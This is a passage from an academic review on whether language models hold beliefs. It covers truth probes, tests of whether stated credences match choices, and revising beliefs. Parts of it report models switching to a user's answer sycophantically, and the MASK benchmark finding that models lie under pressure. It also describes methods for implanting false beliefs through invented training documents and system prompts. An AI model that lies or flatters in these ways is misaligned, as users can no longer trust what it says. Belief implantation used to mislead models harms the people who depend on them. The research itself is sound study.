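Poulis and colleagues also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. With the question added, probes trained on sums transferred better to facts. The network seems to encode truth differently, and more uniformly across subjects, when asked to judge a sentence.

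### Lies, flattery and fiction

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, including on fictional sentences such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". The direction the probes found therefore can't simply represent that something really happened. People also agree with the sentence about Frodo, but they distinguish it from their beliefs about history, and a direction that covers both isn't enough on its own to make that distinction.

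The same probes failed to detect sycophancy. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again after a user with an impressive biography had given an answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55, close to chance, at distinguishing cases in which the model switched to the user's answer from cases in which it kept its own. A probe trained on such cases distinguished them almost perfectly, so the activations did differ. Ying and colleagues call the switches "sycophantic lying", but the model may have been persuaded, as a person might be by a mathematician with a doctorate. If so, a truth probe should accept the new answer.

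Training seems to be partly responsible. In the base version of the model, a probe trained on four of the kinds of truth together scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers, compared with 0.62 after post-training. Post-training had moved the representation of these answers further from that of ordinary falsehoods. A probe that works on a base model may therefore miss falsehoods that later training encourages. (Training a model on invented facts is a different test, because it may change what the model believes as well as what it says.)

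Ying and colleagues conclude that truth directions of every degree of generality coexist. A single probe trained on all their material, including the sycophantic answers, did well on all of it. After they removed the most general directions from the activations, they could still find others that worked for only one kind of truth.

### Truth over the course of a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a factuality direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The direction reversed too, so that false answers to basic science questions now looked factual. It apparently corresponded to which answer was appropriate. They then fitted a new direction using questions asked with and without the opposite-day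 prompt, so that it would mark the same answers as true in both cases.

Even this direction reversed on some questions during longer conversations. The researchers replayed two conversations that Gemma hadn't written. By the end of the first, in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, the answer that the direction marked as more factual for "Do you experience qualia?" had switched from "No" to "Yes" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). The same happened to questions about chakras after the second, in which the chatbot declares itself a god. Answers to unrelated questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly where they were.

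In another script, two models argue about whether they are conscious, and the direction swung back and forth as they took turns. This fits better with the direction marking what is true according to the character who is speaking than with the model being persuaded, because a believer can change her mind during a conversation but is unlikely to do so at every turn. A story clearly framed as science fiction had a much weaker effect, which also suggests that the effect depends on the role the model is playing. The stability of the unrelated answers is more like belief, which shouldn't change with the speaker, but the conversations didn't test that stability much because they were about other things.

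### How the evidence meets the four standards

Truth directions meet the standard of accuracy better than Herrmann and Levinstein's other standards. For short, settled facts, probes are right well over 90% of the time on topics outside the probes' training data. Their failures on harder questions count against accuracy only where the model itself can find the answer.

The evidence for coherence is good for negation and weaker for everything else. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) finds that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negations. Bürger and colleagues' probe scored only 75% on sentences that joined two claims with "and" or "or". Judging each claim separately with 94% accuracy and combining the verdicts would give at least 88%, assuming independent mistakes. The choice of layer may partly explain the probe's low score, because Poulis and colleagues got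 good results for "and" in a later layer. But sorting sentences into true and false is a weak test of coherence, because credences also have to add up when the model is unsure, and these experiments used sentences with a definite answer.

Language models have a shared truth direction for simple facts about many subjects, and it is clearer in larger models. It doesn't extend reliably to counting or flattery unless researchers include those in the probe's training data. This limits how far researchers can trust a probe where they can't check its results, but it needn't be evidence against belief if models, like people, store their beliefs in fragments.

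Of the four standards, use has the weakest support. Marks and Tegmark changed the model's judgments of whether sentences were true, but a belief should also affect what the model does with the information, such as the directions it gives a driver. Ying and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B choose between right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Pushing the activations along directions for a single kind of truth raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 5% on average, while pushing them along the most general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and the general direction was partly based on sycophantic answers, which may have distorted it. Still, a single state has to meet all four standards to be a good candidate for belief, and here the direction that covered the most subjects didn't help the model answer. Ying and colleagues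 suggest that this direction may just be a mixture of narrower ones, which are the ones the model actually uses.

### Sensitivity to truth

Shanahan's claim that a model's internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth is too strong. Probes can identify which negated sentences are true, even though the more likely ending for a negated sentence usually makes it false.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose how predicting text could produce this sensitivity. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts, and much later in training began to separate true statements from false ones, which lowered its loss on the tokens that followed. Pre-trained language models showed a similar pattern.

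Of the hundred texts about Rwanda, twenty are by careless writers who name Tanzania instead. A predictor that can recognise those writers' earlier mistakes reduces its average loss on the country's name from 0.50 to about 0.35. To recognise them, it must represent true and false claims differently in some way, and only next-token prediction rewards that difference.

This sensitivity depends on what people have written. If every text gave Tanzania as the answer, the network would presumably mark that answer as true, and Marks and Tegmark admit that they can't distinguish truth from what is commonly believed. But such an error would be a reason to call the network's belief false rather than to deny that it had one, as with the network trained on invented geography.

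Shanahan's point that a model with only text can't check the facts for itself still stands. The reversals in the study of conversations, which he co-wrote, are closer to what worried him, because the model's representation of truth on the topic under discussion changes with what is said in the conversation, even though the facts stay the same.

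## Whether a single degree of belief predicts what a model says and chooses

A belief should guide choices as well as statements, and researchers can study a model's choices without looking inside it. If a doctor thinks a patient probably has kidney disease, she should say so when asked, order a test and accept a bet on the result at fair odds. Anyone who knew the strength of her belief could predict all three. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether the same is true of language models. They start from interpretationism and measure how good the predictions are, without trying to settle whether interpretationism is right.

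### Sixteen questions about each case

The test has 500 cases in each of three subjects. In the first, the model reads the profile of a patient from a US health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf, which most of the players are also trying to work out about each other. In the third, it reads a description of a social science experiment and judges which of two groups gave the higher average answer.

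Smolin and Wilder asked 16 questions about each case, each in a separate prompt. The table shows the questions about kidney disease, and the answers to expect from a model whose degree of belief that the patient has the disease is 0.15.

| Question | Number of versions | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is the probability that the patient has the disease? | 1 | About 0.15 |
| Which of five ranges contains the probability? | 1 | 13.02% to 29.72% |
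| How likely is it, from "very unlikely" to "very likely"? | 1 | Probably "somewhat unlikely" |
| Should the patient have a screening test? | 1 | Depends on how bad the model thinks each mistake would be |
| Should the patient have the test, if the rule is to test at a probability of at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%? | 4 | Yes, yes, no, no |
| Should the patient have the test, if missing a case is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as costly as a needless test? | 4 | Yes, yes, no, no |
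| Would you take a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise? | 4 | Yes, yes, no, no |

The last three rows present the same four decisions in different ways. A bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 is worth taking if the probability of winning is above 0.20, and the same calculation applies if missing a case is four times as bad as a needless test. A model might still answer the different versions differently, as people often do.

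The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The others were two larger Gemma 3 models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

### One hidden number

Smolin and Wilder suppose that for each case there is a hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, which is the model's degree of belief. If *P* is the probability that the model answers yes to a certain yes–no question, then

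ln[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = α + β ln[*z*/(1 − *z*)]

Each question has its own α and β, which together determine a threshold, the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no. The larger β is, the more sharply the model's answers change around the threshold. Suppose the threshold for ordering a test is 0.20. If β is 2, the model orders the test about 17% of the time when *z* is 0.10 and 75% of the time when *z* is 0.30. If β is 10, it almost never orders the test at 0.10 and almost always does at 0.30. The model's stated probabilities are assumed to scatter around *z* itself, which fixes the scale of *z*.

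The equation has to be this restrictive because otherwise a single number could encode any behaviour. Thirteen yes-no answers can form 8,192 patterns, so someone could divide the range from 0 to 1 into 8,192 slices and assign one pattern to each. Then *z* would predict every answer, even if the answers were incoherent, but it would be a code rather than a degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder prevent this by requiring β to be positive, so that a higher *z* makes every yes more likely. They also tried a more flexible curve and a version with two hidden numbers, and neither predicted the answers noticeably better.

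They estimated the thresholds and slopes from about four-fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they inferred *z* from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others.

### How well the number predicts

In one version of the test, Smolin and Wilder used the three answers about likelihood to predict the 13 decisions, and in the other they did the reverse. Their main measure is concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly ranks a pair of patients, one whom the model would test and one whom it wouldn't. Guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, with an *R*² of about 0.6 to 0.9. The weakest models scored much lower, though their choices still tended to follow *z* loosely.

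A harder test used one α and one β for all the decisions with a stated rule, cost or bet. Smolin and Wilder estimated these from two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predicted answers to the third, or did the same with two of the three subjects. They still inferred *z* for each new case from the model's other answers about it, so they carried over only the rule connecting belief to choice. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases almost perfectly and had an *R*² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, even when both the presentation and the subject were new. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The result for the most capable models is hard to explain if they merely associate phrases with decisions, since a bet about a werewolf and a rule for testing patients have few phrases in common.

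For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. For example, if the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability alone would give at least 0.86.

Weaker models often ranked the cases sensibly but used the wrong cut-off. They might order a test only when the probability was above 0.40, although the instructions implied a cut-off of 0.20. Their cut-offs also varied with how the problem was presented, and were often higher for bets. The strongest models mostly didn't show these effects. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models have degrees of belief but don't hold them directly as probabilities.

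They admit that "a skeptic could certainly accept all of" their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief. For example, a hospital's risk calculator adds up points for age, blood pressure and so on, and recommends a test if the total is high enough. This single number predicts its recommendations perfectly, but few people would say the calculator believes anything. However, the calculator does only one thing, whereas the same language model can judge patients, liars and experiments, and can apply its judgment to a decision described in a new way. That makes a graded form of belief more plausible. The study didn't examine whether anything inside the network corresponds to *z*, which a representationalist would still want to know.

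### When the reasoning branches

The reasoning a model writes before it answers varies from one run to the next. To see how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per subject. They asked for a probability five times after each piece, which gave 750 answers per model and subject.

Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike. The shared reasoning typically explained about half the variance among answers about the same case. Suppose the probabilities a model gives for one Werewolf player have a standard deviation of 0.10. Among answers that share a piece of reasoning, it would be about 0.07. (The figure leaves out differences between cases, so it doesn't mean that half of a model's opinion comes from its reasoning.)

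In a second experiment, the researchers asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. Answers after one piece of reasoning helped predict answers after another, presumably because both came from the same trained network. Predictions were usually better, and sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning.

A person who applies what she knows to a case and then makes up her mind would show the same pattern. A system that simply continued the text would show it too, because a high probability is a natural thing to write after reasoning that describes a player as suspicious. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, but it does show that the reasoning changes what the model goes on to say and choose, which matters for deciding what holds the belief.

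### Models that bet against their own forecasts

In earlier experiments, models' choices agreed much less with what they said. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, they gave each model the market's probability and up to $100 to bet, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

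Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.70 and the market gives it 0.80. The model should bet against the event, because a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 80 cents but is worth only 70 cents by the model's own estimate. No model chose the right side more than 79% of the time in any version of the experiment, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side more than half the time. Most of the models could do the calculation, since all but one chose the right side every time in a practice round with a fair coin. If the models treated the market's probability as evidence and moved towards it, they should have made a smaller bet on the same side.

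When Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising money to maximising its logarithm, which calls for more cautious bets, the models still mostly chose the same sides. So something fairly stable was guiding the bets, but it wasn't the probability the researchers had measured.

Two other experiments gave mixed results. In one, models had a reliable search tool and were told to use it only if they were unsure, but for most models, low confidence was only moderately related to searching. In the other, when a user told the models that their answers were wrong, they sometimes gave up answers they were confident about and kept ones they doubted.

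*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang, Wilder and colleagues, 2026) compares models' stated probabilities with their diagnoses in four medical tasks. Its tests don't assume anything about how bad a model thinks each mistake would be. One test checks whether a model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. A doctor's decisions would contain such information if she gave patients in two groups the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnosed it only in the first group, and the disease turned out to be more common in that group.

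All the models failed this test to some extent in every task. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. A second test checked whether a higher stated probability moved a model towards decisions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and task clearly failed, though six others showed no clear movement.

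The models did worse when Yamin and colleagues checked their probabilities against one another. If a model gives a patient a 0.3 chance of high blood sugar, and a 0.5 chance of diabetes with high blood sugar and 0.1 without it, its overall chance of diabetes should be 0.22. The models' answers usually differed from such averages by more than an ordinary statistical program's did. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that stronger models mostly follow the rules of probability within a conversation but often break them across separate conversations.

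Models also depart from the rules when they take in new evidence. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of having models do this. Some gave almost the probabilities that Bayes's rule requires, while others followed a rule of thumb that often worked better than Bayes's rule. This can happen when a model's assumptions are wrong. Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of being ill and estimates that a certain test result is four times as likely in ill patients as in healthy ones. After that result, Bayes's rule gives 50%. An answer of 35% would be inconsistent with the model's own estimates, but more accurate if 35% of such patients are ill. So these inconsistencies are better evidence that a model's opinions conflict than that it has none.

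Most of these experiments used post-trained models. However, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that among models trained only to predict text, larger and more capable ones revise their probabilities more consistently with Bayes's rule. Text prediction alone can therefore produce some of this coherence.

### Whether the results conflict

The three studies that compare statements with choices had no models in common.

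| Study | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small | Frequent mismatches, even in strong models |
| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5 (minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout | Small mismatches in the strongest models |
| Smolin and Wilder | Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra | One number predicts the strongest models' answers well |

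Part of the difference comes from the methods. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best possible one, given the model's stated confidence. Smolin and Wilder's main test is easier to do well on because it estimates each threshold from the model's own behaviour, so a model that always requires better odds than it should can still score well. But a model that often bet on the wrong side would do badly on either test, so newer models are probably also more coherent.

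Ability only partly explains consistency. Pal and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. Across their experiments, consistency had an average correlation of 0.51 with task performance and only 0.17 with how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

The kind of task also matters, and recent models still show a gap between the probabilities they state and the choices they make. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 leading models to predict market movements that nobody could predict. As he added more professional-looking market data, the share of cases in which they committed to a prediction rose from 6.5% to 54.0%, but the probabilities they stated barely changed. Fabricated data had about the same effect as real data. These percentages are averages across models that differed widely, as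 four never committed and three committed whatever data they saw.

In Smolin and Wilder's equation, the data seem to have changed the threshold for acting but not *z*. A person might likewise become bolder after seeing an impressive chart without becoming any surer of the outcome. Her belief would be real, but we would also need to know about the chart to predict her choice.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports something similar in agents that make a series of decisions. The agents changed their preferred action 682 times, but at least one of six reports about the current situation switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from the best action to a worse one, all six reports stayed correct. The reports helped somewhat to predict when an agent was about to make a worse choice. A chess player can see the whole board correctly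 and still make a bad move, so a correct report followed by a bad decision isn't strong evidence that the report expressed no belief. But these findings do show that Smolin and Wilder's results for single decisions may not carry over to longer tasks.

Studies of when models decline to answer give conflicting evidence on whether stated confidence predicts a model's choices. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence predicts whether a model will stand by an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. We would expect this of a belief, because people act on false beliefs as readily as on true ones. But *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models keep answering even when the penalty for a wrong answer is so heavy that, given their stated confidence, they should abstain.

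### Whether anyone has measured a credence

A mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its choices might come from faulty measurement. Keeling and Street examine three methods of measuring credences in language models. They argue that even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them accurately.

The simplest way to measure a model's degree of belief is to ask the model. But sampling is random, so a model that says 75% might have said 60% on another run, and a single report could differ from its actual degree of belief by chance.

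Researchers can also estimate a model's credence by asking it the same question many times. If it names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 runs, they may infer a credence of about 0.95. But lowering the temperature, or allowing only the most probable tokens, can make the answers more uniform. Keeling and Street suggest avoiding this distortion by using the temperature from training and allowing every token. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it.

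The third method reads the probabilities of the possible answers directly. Suppose a model reads "Is Burundi south of Rwanda?" and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.10, "Probably" 0.12 and irrelevant words 0.08. Its credence might be:

- 0.60, if only "Yes" counts;
- 0.70, if "Sure" counts as well;
- 0.875, if we also ignore everything except "Yes", "Sure" and "No".

The last figure leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an opinion about Burundi. There is no obvious way to combine a 0.12 probability of saying "Probably" with the other probabilities. Rewording the question can also change all of these numbers.

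Smolin and Wilder's method avoids some of these problems because it treats each answer as an imperfect measurement of the belief. If the answers were mostly noise, *z* couldn't predict new ones. But Keeling and Street take a credence to be a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour, not just a number that summarises it. On that view, if *z* predicts new answers, that is good evidence that the answers have a common cause, but we would need further evidence that this cause is a credence.

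Reading a model's estimates from its activations doesn't necessarily settle what it believes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models playing strategic games often fail to act on accurate estimates, whether the models state them or a probe reads them from the activations. One objection is that a different internal representation may govern the model's actions. The paper argues that this makes little difference, because the model is failing to use information it has either way. That is a fair reply about how well models play, but the difference matters a great deal for what they believe, because an estimate that the model doesn't act on fails the standard of use.

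### What failures can show

Critics often argue that a model lacks an ability because it fails when the task changes slightly. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the robustness strategy. A critic applying it to belief would argue that because a model's bets contradict its forecasts, the forecasts never expressed beliefs. The strategy works well when the failures fit a particular rival explanation. For example, if a student passes only her own tutor's tests, she has probably memorised the answers.

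The usual reply distinguishes competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what somebody does on a given occasion. Tired people, for example, garble sentences in languages they speak well. People's choices can also depend on wording. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people and asked participants to choose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble. When the certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it. When it was described as 400 people dying, 22% did. Few would conclude from this that the participants had no beliefs about how many people would die.

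This reply needs independent evidence of competence, because otherwise we could credit anything with perfect beliefs and blame every failure on performance. There is plenty of such evidence for people and some for models. The practice round with the coin showed that most of Pal and colleagues' models understood betting. Asking three of the models to state their confidence after each answer also made them more consistent in defending the answers they were confident about. The improvement was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 when the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling, but only 0.01 when they used output probabilities.

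Smolin and Wilder's weaker models are a clearer example. They set thresholds in the wrong place, but this seems to be a failure of performance, because their choices still depended on a common ranking of the cases. If the ranking had changed with every question, there would have been no stable opinion behind their choices.

### Statements under pressure

Tests of whether models lie also assume that a model can believe something other than what it says. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept. Their test has four steps:

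1. A prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance while writing a press statement.
2. In separate prompts, the researchers ask about the same fact neutrally three times. If it is a yes–no matter, they add two questions about related details.
3. Another language model works out what each answer implies about the fact. If the neutral answers conflict, the tested model counts as having no belief.
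4. A program records a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts the neutral answers.

In the published scores, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63.0%. These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate when asked neutrally, but tended to lie more. The honesty score is the share of cases without a lie. It includes evasive answers and cases where the model has no consistent belief, so a model with no beliefs would get a perfect score.

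The test assumes that the neutral answers reveal what the model believes, and that the model still believes it under pressure. To protect the second assumption, Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claim to offer new evidence, since these might change what the model believes. They also built the intention to mislead into the situations instead of checking for it in each answer. For one of the six types of prompt, they don't measure belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that the model's hidden instructions supply the facts for this type, and that the test assumes the model accepts them.

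A sceptic could say that the model plays a helpful expert when asked neutrally and a press officer when asked for a statement, and that we have no more reason to treat one role's answers as its beliefs than the other's. After GPT-4o made its statements, Ren and colleagues prompted it to leave the role and asked whether what it had said was true. Its replies agreed with the test's result 83.6% of the time. But this follow-up is much like a neutral question, so the sceptic would expect the same agreement.

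A better test would have the model make a decision while it was still under pressure. Suppose a model acting for a car company writes that the brakes are safe, and then has to decide which parts to order for next month's repairs. If it orders thousands of replacement brakes, it is relying on the belief that the brakes are unsafe, despite what it wrote. Smolin and Wilder's results make it more plausible that neutral answers reveal what guides a capable model's choices, but none of their 16 questions gave the model a reason to lie.

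## Whether models hold and revise beliefs as a believer would

If a model believes that a car's brakes are unsafe, it should also expect accidents, even when it writes a press statement saying the brakes are safe. It should revise that belief in response to good test results, but not just because somebody keeps insisting that the brakes are fine. To test whether models behave this way, researchers try to change what a model accepts and see what else changes.

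### Vipers and vertebrates

In an early study, *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) trained models with about 100 million parameters to answer factual questions or to judge claims true or false, then checked whether the answers were consistent. Given two wordings of the same question, the models gave the same answer 69.5% of the time on one set of questions and 25.8% on another.

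When the models correctly judged a claim such as "A viper is a vertebrate", they also correctly judged a claim that follows from it, such as "A viper has a brain", 85.6% of the time. They may have inferred the second fact from the first, or they may have learned the two separately. A model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models were consistent in this way only 16.5% of the time.

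Hase and colleagues then adjusted the parameters to change one answer at a time. This usually worked for the answer itself, but it also changed answers that should have stayed the same. For example, they changed which award a person had won and checked whether the model still gave the same answer about where she had studied. At best, 48% of such unrelated answers stayed the same after one edit, and about 7% after ten edits in a row. They also mapped which answers changed together, and the connections looked random.

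They concluded that the models had the qualities of belief only to a limited extent. The largest models now have thousands of times as many parameters, so the numbers are out of date, but researchers still ask the same questions.

### What should follow from a changed fact

An edit can also fail a test because the test is unfair. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that it is often unclear what else should change when one fact is edited. A model that learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots could conclude that both are American or that both are Canadian. If it learns that the Moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also conclude that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and called it rock. An edit also comes without a source, whereas a person who heard that Seattle's Space Needle was in London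 would want to know who said so.

To have a clear standard for how a model should revise its beliefs, researchers invented a world in which facts about people were related, so that where someone studied affected which job they were likely to have. They trained a network with 83 million parameters on sentences about this world, edited individual facts in the network, and calculated what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from each edit. In one case, they changed the university that a woman had attended, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited network gave the new university as her school but didn't update her occupation. Across all the cases where an edit should have changed a second answer, the network got that answer right 1% of the time.

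This failure is striking, but the network was tiny and had apparently never learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean. The editing method may also help explain the failure. A few steps of training on one sentence make that sentence more probable, but there is no obvious reason they should trigger whatever process a model normally uses to take in new information.

### Whether models ought to be coherent

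In *Are language models rational?* (2024), Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues ask whether language models are like people, who can be irrational, or like toasters, which can't be because nobody expects them to be consistent. They start from the idea that beliefs are supposed to be true. If you aren't the head chef of a French restaurant, it's a mistake to believe that you are, but not to imagine it.

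They argue that nothing inside a base model is supposed to be true in this sense. Its internal states serve their function if they help predict the training text, and a false but simpler picture of the world might help more. Because the training text is full of contradictions, there is no reason to require the states to be coherent either. Training for truthfulness can give those states a new function, so a post-trained model might have beliefs, and it would then be irrational if they conflicted.

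Coherence matters to anything that aims at the truth, because incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that Burundi is south of Rwanda and 0.5 that it isn't. If we penalise each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, the total penalty is 0.34 if Burundi is to the south and 0.74 if it isn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would give 0.32 or 0.72, so they are more accurate either way. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that are more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be.

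Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a model might acquire beliefs if its developers chose the training text because it was true, but not if the text just happened to be true. On this view, two networks could be identical and yet only one have beliefs, because their developers had different reasons for choosing the text. The argument seems more useful for deciding when to criticise a model for contradicting itself than for deciding whether it believes anything. Even then, it may be hard to tell whether a post-trained model that contradicts itself is reasoning badly or faithfully reproducing its training text.

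They also say that a model doesn't revise its beliefs when someone edits it, because the change comes from outside. If a surgeon altered Bob's brain so that he believed Burundi was north of Rwanda, Bob wouldn't have responded to any reason, though we could still ask whether his beliefs were now coherent. In 2024 they thought that norms for revising beliefs didn't yet apply to language models, because the models had nothing that clearly qualified as evidence. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message now seems to have some evidence.

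### A cake baked at 450°F

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did the most thorough study of what happens when researchers implant a false belief. They used 24 false facts, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B, and wrote a detailed story around each to make its implications clearer. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to absurdities, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

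One study compared three ways of implanting a fact in a language model. The first was to put a persuasive description in the model's instructions. The second was to edit the parameters directly, one short statement at a time. The third was to train the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted.

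They then measured what they call "belief depth": whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept the fact under challenge, and whether its activations for the fact resembled those for things it really knew. One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The table shows some of the tests and what to expect from a model that believes this false fact.

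| Test | Example | What a believer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write the code for a smart oven | Set the oven to 450°F for cakes |
| Consequence | Advise a commercial bakery on safety rules about heat | Plan for hotter ovens |
| Rough estimate | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment | Allow for the effect of the extra heat on how long ovens last |
| Challenge | Defend the answer against another model for four turns | Keep to 450°F unless the other model gives a good reason to change |

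The instructions and the documents led models to use most of the false facts in related tasks. Direct editing mostly failed, as it might implant one consequence of a fact but not a coherent set of them. The documents worked partly because they were varied. When Slocum and colleagues instead trained a model on paraphrases of a single description, it answered direct questions just as well but used the fact much less when answering indirect ones.

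However, using a fact in related tasks doesn't show that a model believes it, because the model could be playing a part. One invented fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked how to redesign a finance degree, a model with this fact in its instructions and a model trained on the documents gave nearly identical answers. Both recommended neuroscience courses and cited the same invented brain scans.

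Models given false instructions and models trained on false documents responded differently when challenged. The researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. A model with false instructions about a 2022 Kansas vote on an abortion amendment then correctly answered that the amendment had failed, while a model trained on false documents still answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%. Models trained on documents also usually kept asserting the plausible false claims through a four-turn debate. More time to think made little difference. One reasoning model acknowledged that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

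Another experiment tested pretence more directly by telling a model to pretend that a fact was true. The model readily gave false answers in ordinary conversation, but it dropped many of the plausible facts when a false answer would have caused real harm. Models trained on documents were much more likely to keep them. This is some of the best evidence that the training produced something like belief, since people also tend to stop pretending when the stakes are high.

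Models did not adopt the absurd facts in the same way. A model trained to accept the cubic law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it. The new training had not replaced what the model had learned earlier.

An ordinary truth probe of the network's internal states classified most facts implanted through documents as true, and the real facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for facts that were only in the instructions, so it couldn't distinguish a deeply held fact from a shallow one. A stricter probe, trained to tell implanted falsehoods from truths of every kind, identified most of the falsehoods. It missed only the most plausible ones from the documents, which were all the events after the model's training data ended and three of the five from before. This doesn't show that the model disbelieved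 the falsehoods the probe identified, because the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up traces of those.

### Belief on request

Training a new model for every fact is slow. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe whatever they put in a marked space in its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about thousands of different facts, putting the relevant fact in that space each time, and then tested it on new facts.

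The original model usually went along with such a fact but mentioned where it came from. It presented the fact as its own knowledge 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The researchers also translated the model's activations into words while it answered. In the original model, words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared more often when the fact was false. In the retrained model, false facts looked like true ones.

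The new beliefs were shallower than those from separate training. When a user asked whether the model was sure and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, it backed down more often than models that had each learned a single fact from documents. A belief that appears and disappears with the contents of a marked space is also odd. A person can't believe something just because someone asks her to, though she may well believe a briefing from a source she trusts.

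Separate training also made models worse at telling real things from invented ones. A false belief about cakes shouldn't make anyone worse at telling a real river from an invented one, so some effects of implanting the fact were not consequences of believing it.

### Poor evidence

A believer should also care where information comes from. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a notice saying the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the absurd facts. When asked, the models could easily identify such documents as untrustworthy, but they learned from them anyway. It also made little difference whether the people and institutions in the documents looked credible.

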